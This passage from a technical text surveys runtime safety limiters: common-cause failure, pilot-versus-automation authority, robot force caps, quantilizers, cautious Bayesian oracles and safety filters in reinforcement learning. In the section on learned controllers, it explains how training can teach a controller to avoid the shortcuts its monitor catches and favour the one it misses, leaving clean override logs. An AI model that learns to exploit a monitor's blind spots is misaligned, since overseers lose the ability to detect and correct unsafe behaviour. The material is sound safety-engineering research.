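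*k* is easy to get wrong because it is the limiter's miss rate on the hazards that the operator fails to handle, which may differ greatly from its miss rate on all hazards. Suppose engineers test a limiter on 1,000 hazards and it misses 100. The operator would fail on 20 of the 1,000. If the two fail independently, the limiter misses about 2 of those 20, and *k* is 0.1. But if low sun blinds both the operator and the limiter's camera, the limiter might miss 16 of the 20. Its other 84 misses would be on hazards that the operator handles anyway. The limiter still misses 100 of the 1,000 hazards, but *k* is now 0.8 and the limiter is a net loss.

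Engineers call this *common-cause failure*. A shared sensor is the obvious cause, but a shared map or a shared assumption about road grip has the same effect. Measuring *k* directly takes a long time when the operator rarely fails. In the model, the operator fails once every 50,000 hours, so collecting 20 failures would take a million hours of operation.

### Reaction time

A limiter can also succeed where a skilled operator fails, because it reacts sooner. For example, a driver might take 1.5 seconds to start braking and a limiter 0.2 seconds. At 30 metres per second, the car covers 45 metres before the driver brakes, but only 6 metres before the limiter does. Braking at 6 metres per second squared takes another 75 metres, so the car stops after 120 metres with the driver and 81 metres with the limiter.

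If an obstacle appears 100 metres ahead, the limiter stops the car with 19 metres to spare, while the driver hits it at about 15 metres per second. Better braking technique would not make up for the lost 39 metres. A driver who fails on 2 percent of hazards overall may therefore fail on nearly all those that appear between 81 and 120 metres away, unless there is room to swerve. If the obstacle appears closer than 81 metres, the limiter can't prevent the collision either, but it reduces the impact speed.

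The advantage depends on how much warning the operator gets. Inagaki (2005), in *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety*, contrasts aircraft with cars. A collision-avoidance advisory in an airliner comes 15 to 35 seconds before the two aircraft would be closest to each other, and pilots have 5 seconds to respond. A collision warning in a car may come only a few seconds before impact.

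Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, compare a warning with automatic braking when the car ahead slows sharply and the driver hasn't reacted. Automatic braking prevents the accident if the computer recognises both the danger and the driver's inaction. A warning works only if the driver also responds in time:

P(prevented by warning) = P(prevented by braking) × P(driver responds).

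The last factor is at most 1, so automatic braking prevents at least as many accidents as a warning does. But it does more damage when the computer is wrong, because a needless emergency stop can lead to a rear-end collision. Suppose a false warning costs 0.2 instead of 1 and warnings never cause accidents. The total cost then falls from 0.06 to 0.01, and the warning is the better choice if drivers respond in time in more than 72 percent of cases.

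Inagaki and Sheridan's formulas use the same detection probability whether or not the driver has noticed the danger. They therefore leave out conditions such as fog, which can keep both the driver and the computer from detecting it.

### Who should decide to reject a take-off?

If an engine fails during the take-off run, the pilot must either stop on the runway or take off anyway and make an emergency landing. The standard rule is to stop below a speed called V1 and continue at or above it. V1 varies with the aircraft's weight, the runway and other conditions. The rule is simple, but Inagaki (2003) points out in *Adaptive Automation* that the pilot has only one or two seconds to notice the alert, understand the situation, decide and start closing the throttles. Inagaki's original paper on the problem noted that wrongly rejected take-offs ending in overruns were reported every year.

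Inagaki's model assumes that the engine sensor can give a false alert. The pilot can also be wrong, since a burst tyre or a bird strike may produce similar symptoms, or may hesitate because it is unclear whether the alert is true. Wrong and late decisions have costs that depend on the situation. From the expected loss after an alert, Inagaki proved that neither the pilot nor the computer should always have the final decision:

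- Far below V1, the pilot should have authority.
- Almost at V1, the computer should have authority if the pilot might hesitate over whether the engine has really failed.
- Between these speeds, the better choice depends on the situation.

The pattern exists because delay becomes more dangerous as the aircraft speeds up. At low speed, a pilot who takes another second to rule out a false alert still has plenty of runway left. Near V1, an aircraft moving at 70 metres per second uses up 70 metres of runway in that second and may no longer be able to stop. The boundary between the zones depends on how likely each outcome is and how bad it would be, and someone has to estimate both.

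Inagaki also proved that pilots could keep authority throughout only if the cockpit display changed. An "Engine failure" message means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, and pilots sometimes misinterpret it. Inagaki proposed showing "Go" or "Abort" instead. In later experiments, however, Inagaki, Takae and Moray found that decisions were less accurate with better displays alone than when authority shifted between pilot and computer.

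Flight crews already divide this authority, partly to save time. *Rejected Takeoff Authority* (Albright, 2019) describes airlines where the first officer, when flying, can abort the takeoff without waiting for the captain's approval. In most business-aviation departments with highly experienced pilots, either pilot can call for an abort, and the pilot flying must carry it out.

### Should the operator have the last word?

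Inagaki's result conflicts with the principle that a person must always keep final authority over the machine. This principle belongs to human-centred automation, a school of design that includes Charles Billings and David Woods. One reason for it is that computers fail. If a faulty computer can overrule the operator, the operator has to watch it constantly on top of the normal work. Another reason is that it seems unfair to blame people for outcomes they had no power to change. Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett calls for team autonomy to safeguard global airspace* reports Pritchett's concern about a legal and ethical gap between authority and responsibility in current aviation rules.

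There is also evidence that people can catch a machine's mistakes. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied staff who screened calls to a child-maltreatment hotline using a computed risk score. The screeners were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. But their decisions could wait for that approval, which makes them very different from decisions that must be made within two seconds.

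William Rouse, an early researcher on adaptive automation, made the opposing case in 1988, arguing that people are least able to instruct and supervise an aid when they need it most, and that someone with attention to spare for the aid could probably do the task without it. A limiter that needs the operator's consent is useless in an emergency that ends before the operator answers.

Having more time doesn't solve the problem if the operator's judgement adds nothing. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) analyses the case of a control-room operator who receives an alert that a milk container is empty and can either start cleaning it or inspect it first. If the operator also thinks it is empty, the probability that it is empty is 0.99997. Inspecting it then has an expected cost of about 750 shekels, compared with less than one for cleaning it immediately. The sensor is so much more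 accurate than the operator that the best policy is to obey every alert, even one that seems false, so the sensor determines the outcome even though the operator formally makes the decision.

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), which supplies the theory behind that example, describes how a rational operator should use a less dominant alarm. The operator should require less evidence of their own before acting after an alert, and more evidence when there is no alert.

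An operator of the limiter in the cost model would find that hard to learn from experience. The limiter raises a false alarm every 20 hours and prevents an accident about every 56,000 hours, which is nearly 2,800 false alarms for every needed override. An operator could work a whole career without seeing a needed override. The limiter still lowers the expected total cost, because an accident costs as much as 10,000 false alarms.

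Suppose this operator can cancel any override in time. Cancelling every false alarm and every override that would have caused an accident saves 0.06 per hour. Cancelling a third of the needed overrides would lose the same amount. Whether the power to cancel helps therefore depends on why the operator fails. An unconscious pilot cancels nothing, so letting F-16 pilots interrupt the manoeuvre does little harm in such cases. But an operator who has misjudged the situation will tend to cancel the overrides that were needed.

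In July 2002, two aircraft collided in mid-air over southern Germany. Their collision-avoidance systems had advised one crew to descend and the other to climb, but both descended. The systems could only advise, so the final choice stayed with the crews. This one accident doesn't show that the systems should have had control, because the same freedom lets pilots ignore an advisory they know to be wrong.

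Some designs act immediately but let the operator regain control. Inagaki adds a level to a standard scale of automation at which the machine announces what it is doing as it acts, to avoid surprising the operator. For unsafe lane changes, Inagaki and Sheridan compare hard protection, which temporarily ignores the driver's steering, with soft protection, which stiffens the wheel but lets the driver override it by steering harder. Hard protection prevents more accidents when the computer is right but does more harm when it is wrong. In earlier driving-simulator experiments by Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, drivers accepted automatic braking more readily than hard protection against a lane change.

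### What changes with a learned controller

A learned controller can react as quickly as its limiter, so the limiter loses its speed advantage. Its value then depends mainly on whether it detects dangers that the controller misses.

Good performance doesn't show that *m* is small. In one experiment in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an unshielded agent learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept violating the safety rule throughout training.

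The errors may also be systematic. A driver who misjudges a bend one evening may take it well the next, but a frozen, deterministic network and all its copies will misjudge it whenever the same input recurs. The network's average failure rate may hide a few situations in which it always fails. A limiter could prevent nearly all of the network's accidents or none, depending on whether it recognises those situations. The controller and the monitor are more likely to fail from the same cause if they are trained on the same data or share parts of a network, a risk that *Towards Safe World Models* identifies in systems that combine prediction and action.

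Training can increase *k* further. Suppose a delivery robot has ten kinds of risky shortcut and tries each ten times a week. Its monitor recognises nine kinds, so each week it overrides 90 attempts and misses 10. With further training to deliver faster, the robot learns to abandon those nine, because an override only delays it. If it now takes the tenth shortcut 50 times a week, misses have increased fivefold and *k* has risen from 0.1 to 1. Because the log now contains no overrides, the robot appears to behave perfectly.

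This can happen only if accidents are too rare in training, or penalised too lightly there, to outweigh the time saved. *Towards Safe World Models* describes a similar effect in planners that search a learned model of the world, in which optimisation can favour actions for which the model's predictions are too optimistic. Applying this to runtime limiters is an inference. *RECREG* (2026) addresses a related weakness. It trains a shield alongside the controller, and the shield may wrongly allow unsafe actions early in learning. The method therefore builds safety into the rule that updates the controller's estimates of future reward, instead of training the controller on task reward alone.

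Training with a limiter also has benefits. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) trains robot policies with the same safety filter they will have when deployed, and argues that they learn strategies that avoid unnecessary overrides. That reduces *f*. The theory defines a perfect filter, but the paper's running example, a robot touchdown game, approximates it with a learned filter, which can have blind spots.

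A designer could avoid steering the controller towards those blind spots by training it without the limiter, but the limiter would then override it more often in use. A limiter whose proof covers every possible command has no blind spots within the proof's conditions, however the controller changes. For a monitor with only a measured miss rate, *k* applies to the limiter paired with one version of the controller, so engineers have to measure *k* again after each round of training.

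## Limits that need no measure of danger

The stopping-distance check works because its designers could define a crash and calculate how close the car was to one. Nobody has a similar formula for a trading program that might set off a market crash, or for a household robot that could do harm in ways its designers never listed. A limiter for such a system has to rely on something else the designer can measure.

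### Capping the amount

A limiter can permit only actions that are too weak to do serious harm. Suppose a robot arm and its load have a moving mass of 10 kilograms. Kinetic energy is ½*mv*², so at 0.25 metres per second they carry 0.31 joules, about as much as a one-kilogram bag of sugar dropped from 3 centimetres. At 1 metre per second they carry 5 joules, about as much as the same bag dropped from half a metre. Holding the speed to 0.25 metres per second therefore limits the energy of any collision, whatever the controller commands and wherever people are standing.

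The argument requires the designer to know how the amount relates to the harm. If each unit can do at most *C* of harm, a cap of *A* units keeps the total harm to at most *C* × *A*. The designer also has to cap the right quantity. If the arm picks up another 10 kilograms, its energy at the same speed doubles, and the speed limit has to fall to 0.18 metres per second to keep the energy at 0.31 joules.

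Safety standards for collaborative robots, which work near people without a fence, start from what a human body can tolerate. The technical specification ISO/TS 15066 was the first to set such biomechanical limits, which cap the force and pressure in a collision. *More safety for humans and machines*, by the sensor manufacturer SICK, reports that the 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, incorporates the whole specification.

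According to IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety company, the standard's second part, ISO 10218-2, distinguishes two kinds of contact. In quasi-static contact, the robot clamps a body part, such as a hand, that can't move away. In transient contact, the robot only pushes the body part aside.

A simple spring model shows why clamping matters. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from the standard. Suppose a hand compresses like a spring with a stiffness *k* of 50,000 newtons per metre, and the permitted force *F* is 150 newtons. The hand can then absorb *F*²/(2*k*), or 0.225 joules, before the force reaches the limit. If the hand is against a table, it has to absorb all the arm's kinetic energy, so the 10-kilogram arm may move at no more than 0.21 metres per second. If the hand is free and has an effective mass of 1 kilogram, the arm pushes it away and much less of the energy goes into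 compression, so the speed limit is 0.70 metres per second.

The model leaves out the motors, which can keep pressing after the arm has stopped. A motionless arm has no kinetic energy but can still crush a hand, so the limiter has to cap the motors' force as well as the arm's speed.

These caps slow movement even when nobody is nearby. At 0.25 metres per second, a two-metre movement takes eight seconds instead of the two it would take at 1 metre per second. A designer could lift the cap while the area is empty, but the limiter would then depend on a sensor to detect people, and the sensor could miss someone.

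A cap also fails when harm is out of proportion to the amount being capped. A push that is harmless from a padded arm can cause a deep wound if the arm is holding a blade. Pressure limits partly solve this problem, and IBF Solutions considers them particularly important for sharp-edged tools and workpieces. But no limit on force or pressure prevents an arm from gently tipping over a beaker of acid. Spending caps on software agents fail in the same way, because deleting a valuable database may cost almost nothing.

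Small harms can add up. A limit of £10 per payment allows a program to spend £10,000 in a thousand payments, so the designer also needs a cap on total spending.

In some emergencies, the safe action is a large one. Suppose a limiter caps braking at 3 metres per second squared so that a false alarm can't throw passengers forward. A car travelling at 20 metres per second towards an obstacle 40 metres ahead would hit it at nearly 13 metres per second, whereas braking at 6 metres per second squared would have stopped it in time. Caps suit a robot arm better because an arm that does too little usually stays where it is.

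### Staying close to trusted behaviour

A designer who can't measure the danger with a single quantity may still have examples of behaviour that has caused little harm so far. Jessica Taylor's 2016 paper on quantilizers turns such examples into a rule with a bound. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by MIRI, the research institute where Taylor worked, describes the method as a compromise between imitating people and maximising a score.

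Let *D* be the trusted distribution, which gives the probability that a trusted operator would choose each action. A *q-quantilizer* ranks the actions by a score, keeps the top fraction *q* of the probability in *D*, and picks at random from what remains. Apart from an adjustment for ties at the cut-off, its probability of choosing an action *a* is

*Q*(*a*) = *D*(*a*)/*q* if *a* is in the top fraction, and 0 otherwise.

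A limiter could apply this rule by drawing many candidate actions from *D*, having the learned controller score them, and choosing at random among the highest-scoring ones. The controller influences the choice through its scores but can't introduce an action of its own.

The bound follows in one line. Let *c*(*a*) be the harm that an action does, which may be unknown but is never negative. Since *Q*(*a*) is at most *D*(*a*)/*q* for every action,

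expected harm = Σ *Q*(*a*)*c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) × Σ *D*(*a*)*c*(*a*).

The last sum is the trusted operator's expected harm. A quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 10 times the trusted operator's when *q* is 10 percent, and at most 100 times when *q* is 1 percent.

Suppose a trusted operator would cause a disaster with one action in a million, and that action scores very well. A program that always takes the highest-scoring action might choose it every time. The quantilizer picks at random from the top 1 percent of the operator's typical actions, which is 10,000 out of a million, so its chance of causing the disaster is one in 10,000. If the disastrous action scores too low to be in the top 1 percent, the chance is zero.

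Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected score. If a rule chose some action more than 1/*q* times as often as the trusted operator, that action might be the only harmful one, and then the bound would fail. So *D*(*a*)/*q* is the highest probability that a rule can safely give an action *a*, and the quantilizer gives that probability to the actions with the highest scores.

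A smaller *q* raises the average score but loosens the bound on harm. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100, lowering *q* from 10 percent to 1 percent raises the average from 95 to 99.5 and makes the harm bound ten times looser. If the trusted operator would never think of the best action, the quantilizer won't choose it at any *q*.

#### When the trusted behaviour is not safe enough

The bound is useless if the trusted behaviour is too dangerous. If trusted operators cause a disaster in 1 percent of cases, a quantilizer with *q* at 1 percent could cause one every time. Showing with 95 percent confidence that their disaster rate is as low as one in a million takes about three million independent harmless actions. A learned imitation of those operators can introduce further errors. If it gives the disastrous action a probability of one in 10,000 instead of one in a million, the bound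 rises to one in 100.

MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers depend heavily on *D* and perform poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad effects. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, explains when the guarantee fails by splitting the true value of an action into the score and a hidden part that the score leaves out. If the hidden part lowers the value of the trusted operators' actions by *k* on average and has an upper limit, a quantilizer's loss is bounded. If that limit is zero, meaning the hidden part can never add value, the expected loss is at most *k*/*q*.

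If the hidden part can be very good as well as very bad, the trusted operators' average may conceal the danger. Suppose they choose each of two actions half the time, one with a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the other with a hidden harm of 1,000. Their average is zero, which looks safe. A quantilizer with *q* at 50 percent always picks the action with the higher score, which may be the harmful one. Carey proves that only pure imitation has a guarantee when hidden benefits and harms have no limit.

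Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed scores, using human demonstrations as the trusted behaviour. In one, a hopping robot earned its score by leaning forward, and the program that maximised the score made it lean until it fell over. The quantilizers beat the score-maximising program on the true objective in all three tasks. But copying all the demonstrations did somewhat better than quantilizing in two of them, a car climbing a hill and a pinball game. A quantilizer clearly beat imitation only in the hopping task, with *q* at 1 percent. The theory provided a guarantee only for pinball. With five training runs per method, the results give stronger support for staying close to the demonstrations than for picking the best of them.

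#### Repeated decisions and emergencies

Repetition weakens the bound when harm comes from a combination of actions. Suppose a disaster requires three particular actions in a row, and a trusted operator has a 1 percent chance of taking each, so the chance of the whole sequence is one in a million. If each action makes up exactly the top 1 percent at its step, a quantilizer with *q* at 1 percent is certain to take all three. If the harms of separate actions add up instead, the total is still at most 100 times the trusted operator's.

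*Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, extends quantilizers to sequences of decisions under a similar assumption about independent harms, and gives a polynomial-time algorithm. Alternatively, ranking whole plans and quantilizing once restores the original bound but requires trusted examples of complete plans.

The rule also limits rare actions that prevent harm as much as rare actions that cause it. If *D* contains an emergency stop only once in 10,000 actions, a quantilizer with *q* at 1 percent makes the stop at most 1 time in 100, even when stopping has the highest score. The designer can use a separate *D* for each situation, since trusted drivers nearly always brake when a child runs into the road. But this requires examples from emergencies, and the limiter has to detect when an emergency is happening.

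One worry about methods that settle for "good enough" is that a program could meet its target by building another program that maximises the score. MIRI responds that a quantilizer is unlikely to do this if trusted operators hardly ever would. However, *Quantilization*, a reference page on LessWrong, the forum where much of this work appeared, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

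### Caution across hypotheses

A limiter can also estimate danger from evidence without relying on a single model of the world. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) consider a set of different theories, one of which is correct. If nobody knows which one, the safe course is to act on the highest estimate of harm from any theory that is still credible.

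Suppose a laboratory robot generates a command to heat a mixture, and the limiter blocks any command with more than a 1 percent chance of harm. The limiter uses three hypotheses about the mixture.

| Hypothesis | Weight given the evidence | Chance of harm if true |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | 90% | 0.1% |
| Slightly reactive | 9% | 2% |
| Explosive | 1% | 60% |

The weighted average chance of harm is 0.87 percent, so a limiter that uses the average allows the heating. The cautious limiter uses the highest estimate among the credible hypotheses. A hypothesis is credible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that hypothesis and all the more plausible ones. The cautious limiter refuses the heating when α is 0.005, because the explosive hypothesis is credible, but allows it when α is 0.1, because only the stable hypothesis is.

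The cautious estimate is reliable as long as the true hypothesis stays in the credible set. Misleading evidence can reduce that hypothesis's weight, but Bengio and colleagues show that it seldom does so drastically. If the true hypothesis starts with a weight of one in 1,000, the chance that its weight ever falls below one in 20,000 is at most 5 percent. So if α is below 0.00005, there is at least a 95 percent probability that the highest estimate never falls below the true chance of harm for any command at any time.

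#### The price of caution

The guarantee requires a very small α, which keeps many far-fetched hypotheses in the set, and one of them may predict harm from almost any action. Bengio and colleagues tested this with a simulated ten-lever slot machine that exploded and ended the game if a payout was too high. The limiter used 1,024 equally likely hypotheses about the payouts. Over 10,000 games per setting, a small α led to few explosions, but the limiter rejected almost every lever and the player earned little. With α close to 1, explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, the cautious limiter performed much like one that used the weighted average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The test therefore doesn't show that the extra caution was worthwhile.

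Even a limiter that knew the true payouts let many games end in explosions when it allowed risks of up to 10 percent per move. Twenty-five moves at exactly 10 percent risk each would end in an explosion 93 percent of the time. To keep the risk over a whole run below a given level, a designer needs to set the threshold for each command much lower than that level.

The game ended when the limiter rejected every lever. A moving car has no equivalent, because coasting is also an action and may be dangerous. If some credible hypothesis predicts too much harm from every option, including the fallback, the threshold can't be used to choose among them.

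The guarantee fails if the limiter's hypotheses don't include the true one. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and a limiter with only two hypotheses, a bias towards heads and an equal bias towards tails. As the tosses accumulate, the limiter assigns almost all the probability to one bias, then to the other, and keeps switching forever because neither hypothesis is true. Conformal calibration, which sets an alarm threshold from past runs, doesn't need a list of hypotheses, but it does need future runs to resemble past ones.

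Bengio and colleagues list these weaknesses as open problems and suggest partial remedies. Hypotheses that explain only the part of the world relevant to a decision might remove the need for one complete and correct model. A neural network could estimate the weights fast enough to use at runtime, but the operator might then learn to exploit the network's errors. They also suggest limiting excessive caution with a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour.

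### A pessimist with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020) had already worked out such a design in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. Their agent combines the operator and the limiter. It ranks its models of the world by plausibility and keeps the top ones until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then chooses the plan whose lowest expected reward across those models is highest.

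Such an agent would avoid anything new, so it can defer to a mentor, who may be a person or a policy already known to be safe. At each decision, it picks one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random, weighted by plausibility. It defers if the mentor's expected reward in that world exceeds its own worst-case reward by more than a random margin. It also defers whenever the best plan it can find has a worst-case reward of zero.

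Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause an event, even if nobody has described the event to it. Suppose, for example, that the event is a fire in a server room. One of the agent's models matches the real world exactly until the first fire and then predicts zero reward forever. The agent cannot distinguish this model from the truth before the first fire, so the model's plausibility relative to the truth never falls. If β is high enough to keep the model in the set, every plan that starts a fire has a worst-case reward of zero. The agent then picks another plan or asks the mentor.

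The probability that the agent respects the precedent throughout its lifetime is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(*c* × *w*),

where *w* is the initial weight of the true model and *c* is the relative weight of the model that predicts zero reward after the event. If *w* is 0.01 and *c* is 0.1, a 99 percent guarantee requires β to be 0.99999. Cohen and Hutter reply that *w* need not stay so small, because the agent can watch the mentor for a long time before it starts making decisions. They also prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor and asks for help less and less often.

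These performance results hold only in the long run, with no limit on how long the agent may do worse than the mentor. Cohen and Hutter also concede that the full calculation is intractable for any rich set of models, though the set needs to be rich to plausibly include the truth. They hope practical approximations will keep the useful properties.

They also consider whether the agent has any advantage over imitation. They answer informally that people often overlook patterns that are 99 percent certain to be real, and a 99 percent pessimistic agent could exploit those. In a toy example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between two actions, one of which always gives twice the reward of the other. The agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time.

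The guarantee for a particular event lapses once that event has happened, even if the mentor caused it. It covers good events as well as bad ones. Suppose a fire breaks out by accident for the first time, and the right response is to flood the room with gas, which has never happened either. A sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably leave that decision to the mentor. Cohen and Hutter's model assumes that the mentor answers every request in time, but a real mentor who has had hardly any requests for years may not be at the controls.

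## Simulations of learned controllers under a limiter

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a limiter need not lower what a controller can achieve, even though it takes options away. If a controller trains under an ideal limiter and keeps it afterwards, it can do as well as the best controller that never fails.

### Training under a perfect limiter

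The proof concerns reinforcement learning, in which a controller tries out commands and learns from rewards. At each step, the controller observes a state *s*, issues a command *a* and receives a reward *r*(*s*, *a*). The system then moves to a new state, possibly at random. The controller tries to maximise its expected *return*, the sum of all future rewards, each multiplied by a factor ρ, slightly below 1, for every step into the future. This setup is a Markov decision process.

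Oh and colleagues add a failure set that the system must avoid with certainty. They take the safe set to be the largest one possible, and call a command safe if every state it could lead to is also in that set. A *perfect limiter* φ turns the operator's command *a* into φ(*s*, *a*) and meets two conditions:

1. φ(*s*, *a*) is safe, whatever *a* is.
2. φ(*s*, *a*) = *a* whenever *a* is already safe.

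Such a limiter blocks every unsafe command and no safe ones. It can replace an unsafe command with any safe command, even a clumsy one.

The controller trains in a *filtered* decision process, which treats the limiter as part of the environment. Issuing action *a* in state *s* has the effect and earns the reward of the limiter's output, φ(*s*, *a*). The controller needs no information about the limiter. If the limiter turns full throttle near a wall into braking, the controller learns that full throttle brakes the car there.

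The theorem has three parts:

- The system never fails during training, whatever the learning algorithm does.
- A learning algorithm that converges in ordinary decision processes also converges in the filtered one.
- If the trained controller comes within ε of the best return in the filtered process, then the controller and limiter together come within ε of the best return that any never-failing policy could earn.

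Safety during training follows from the usual induction argument. Convergence carries over because the filtered process is itself an ordinary decision process. To prove the claim about returns, Oh and colleagues compare two equations for *V*(*s*), the best return available from a state. If the controller may issue only safe commands,

*V*(*s*) = max over safe *a* of { *r*(*s*, *a*) + ρ × expected *V*(next state) }.

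In the filtered process, the controller may issue anything, but the limiter changes what happens:

*V*(*s*) = max over all *a* of { *r*(*s*, φ(*s*, *a*)) + ρ × expected *V*(next state after φ(*s*, *a*)) }.

Suppose braking is worth 4, coasting is worth 6, and accelerating would be worth 9 but is unsafe, so the limiter replaces it with braking. The safe commands are worth 4 and 6, and in the filtered process the three commands are worth 4, 6 and 4. The maximum is 6 in both cases because the limiter makes every command safe and leaves the safe ones unchanged. Since ρ is below 1, the equation has only one solution, so the best return is the same in both processes.

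The theorem assumes that training starts in the safe set, rewards are bounded, the system's behaviour doesn't change over time, and the learning algorithm explores enough to converge. It gives no upper bound on how long convergence takes. It compares the learned controller with the best safe policy, so if the fastest route is dangerous, a controller without a limiter may earn more reward until it crashes.

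### The Safety Gymnasium tests

Oh and colleagues tested the idea in Safety Gymnasium, a standard collection of simulated robot tasks. In the Goal task, a small wheeled robot had to reach a target without hitting any of four pillars or crossing a surrounding wall. In the Circle task, it earned rewards for driving fast along a circle inside a wall.

Each of the robot's observations contained 40 or more numbers, far too many to calculate the safe set exactly. The researchers therefore trained a fallback to avoid obstacles and built two limiters around it. The rollout-based limiter simulated each proposed command followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback, and passed the command if the robot could nearly stop in that time. The value-based limiter used a neural network's estimate of the safety margin.

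They compared these with two methods that used no limiter: a standard learning algorithm and constrained policy optimisation, which is designed to keep the expected number of violations within a budget. They trained each method five times per task.

The controller with the rollout-based limiter committed no violations in either task. The one with the value-based limiter committed some, but fewer than either method without a limiter. In the Goal task, both limited controllers earned about the same return as the standard algorithm, and constrained policy optimisation caught up only after much longer training. In the Circle task, the controller with the rollout-based limiter earned clearly more than all the others and learned faster. Oh and colleagues suggest this is because the task rewards speed near a wall, where an unprotected learner spends much of its training crashing.

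The results agree with the theorem, but neither limiter was perfect. A trained fallback may fail to stop from a state where a better one could, which causes false alarms. The violation counts cover only the training of the driving policy, not the two million steps it took to train the fallback. The researchers chose the value-based limiter's threshold by trying several and keeping the one with the best combination of return and violations.

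The standard algorithm's runs ended at each violation, so a robot that crashed lost all the reward it could still have earned. This is realistic, and *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) recommends it because a crashed vehicle can't carry on. But it means the tests compared a limiter with another way of discouraging crashes, and didn't measure how much reward a robot could earn if it could drive through walls without ending the run.

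Hamilton and colleagues also warn that comparisons of safe learning methods are often unfair. When they repeated earlier studies under equal conditions, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared. Some researchers had given the safe controllers easier starting positions, and others had tuned only their own method. Oh and colleagues gave every method the same number of training steps, but the network they trained with constrained policy optimisation had 64 units per layer, while the others had 256.

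### When the limiter is too cautious

Suppose a delivery robot can reach its destination through a narrow gap, for a reward of 10, or by a detour, for a reward of 7. The gap is safe at low speed, so under a perfect limiter the robot learns to use it and earns 10 per trip. A limiter that requires half a metre more clearance than necessary always blocks the gap. The robot then learns to take the detour and earns 7, and more training cannot recover the other 3 because the robot can never try the gap.

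The proof still holds in a weaker form. If "safe commands" is replaced with "commands that this limiter can output", the same argument shows that training leads to the best return the limiter permits. Training can teach a controller to plan around the limiter, but it can't recover any return that depends on safe commands the limiter wrongly blocks.

Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 simulated controllers on three tasks, including docking a spacecraft in three dimensions under a speed limit that tightened near the target. In an extreme case, a limiter that used a barrier function computed along a fallback's simulated path overrode practically every command. Controllers trained without a limiter docked in 80 percent of tests on their own, but in only 3 percent with this limiter added. Controllers trained under it also docked in 3 percent. The success rate reached 94 percent with a switching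 limiter that enforced the same speed limits, so the limits themselves did not make docking impossible.

### Adding the limiter after training

The delivery robot could also train without any limiter, and the cautious limiter could be added later. The robot would then head for the gap, since it had not learned in training that the gap was closed. When the limiter stopped it at the entrance, it might back off and try again indefinitely, earning nothing. A limiter that reduces the robot's reward by 3 per trip when the robot trains with it would reduce it by 10 when added afterwards.

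When a controller repeatedly commands actions that would cross a limit and the limiter keeps overriding them, the machine oscillates. Engineers call this *chattering*. It wastes time and energy even if every override is correct.

In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) measured the effect on a simulated drone, using a predictive safety filter as the limiter. The drone had five seconds to fly a figure-eight and earned up to one point per control step for staying close to the path, for a maximum of 250. The permitted space was 5 percent smaller than the path, so the drone could not follow the path exactly without leaving that space.

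Some controllers were trained without the limiter, with or without a penalty for breaking limits. Others were trained with three changes: the limiter corrected their commands, they were penalized in proportion to the square of each correction, and every run started from a state that the limiter could certify as safe. The researchers then tested all the controllers with the limiter on and off.

| Training | Return, limiter on | Return, limiter off | Change in motor commands, limiter on | Training steps that broke a limit |
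|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limiter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 16.4 | 82.8% |
| No limiter, penalty of 0.1 per violation | 210.3 | 222.2 | 4.7 | 67.0% |
| Limiter, correction penalty weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 7.5 | 0.22% |
| Limiter, correction penalty weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 3.8 | 0.22% |

With the limiter on, none of the controllers broke a limit in the final tests. Training with the limiter raised the return by about 7 percent compared with adding it afterward to a controller trained without a limiter or penalty. The motor commands also changed less abruptly, a sign of less chattering. But training with an ordinary penalty for violations achieved most of the gain in return. The remaining difference was about 2 percent, small compared with the variation between runs.

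The clearest benefit came during training, when the limiter cut violations from most steps to almost none. This matters a lot if the drone has to learn in the real world. The few remaining violations occurred because the researchers let the limiter exceed the limits slightly when it found no other solution. The limiter made each training step about five times slower in this simulator, though the controllers needed fewer steps to learn.

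The researchers also flew a real drone five times with each controller, on a task with a maximum return of 375. With the limiter on, the controller that had trained without a limiter or penalty scored 263.5, compared with 316.1 for the best one that had trained with the limiter. A controller that had trained with only a penalty scored 311.7. Anticipating the limits therefore raised the return by about 20 percent, but the controller could learn to anticipate them from a penalty, without a limiter.

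Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, report a larger effect. They trained a limiter alongside a controller on a version of the Circle task. A controller that trained through the limiter earned a return of 19.2 and stayed safe in every test, while one that did not earned 9.0 and was unsafe in 1.6 percent of tests. The limiter may also have been worse in the second case, since it learned partly from the controller's behaviour. They also froze a finished limiter and trained a new controller through it. The new controller earned 18.5 with no violations, so a developer may be able to replace the controller without retraining the limiter.

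Training with a limiter can improve other aspects of performance. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), the controller also decides how long to wait before its next command, and longer waits reduce communication. Removing the limiter and its penalty shortened the average wait on a simulated drone from 0.281 to 0.222 seconds. Because the experiment removed both together, it doesn't separate the limiter's effect from the penalty's.

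### Taking the limiter away

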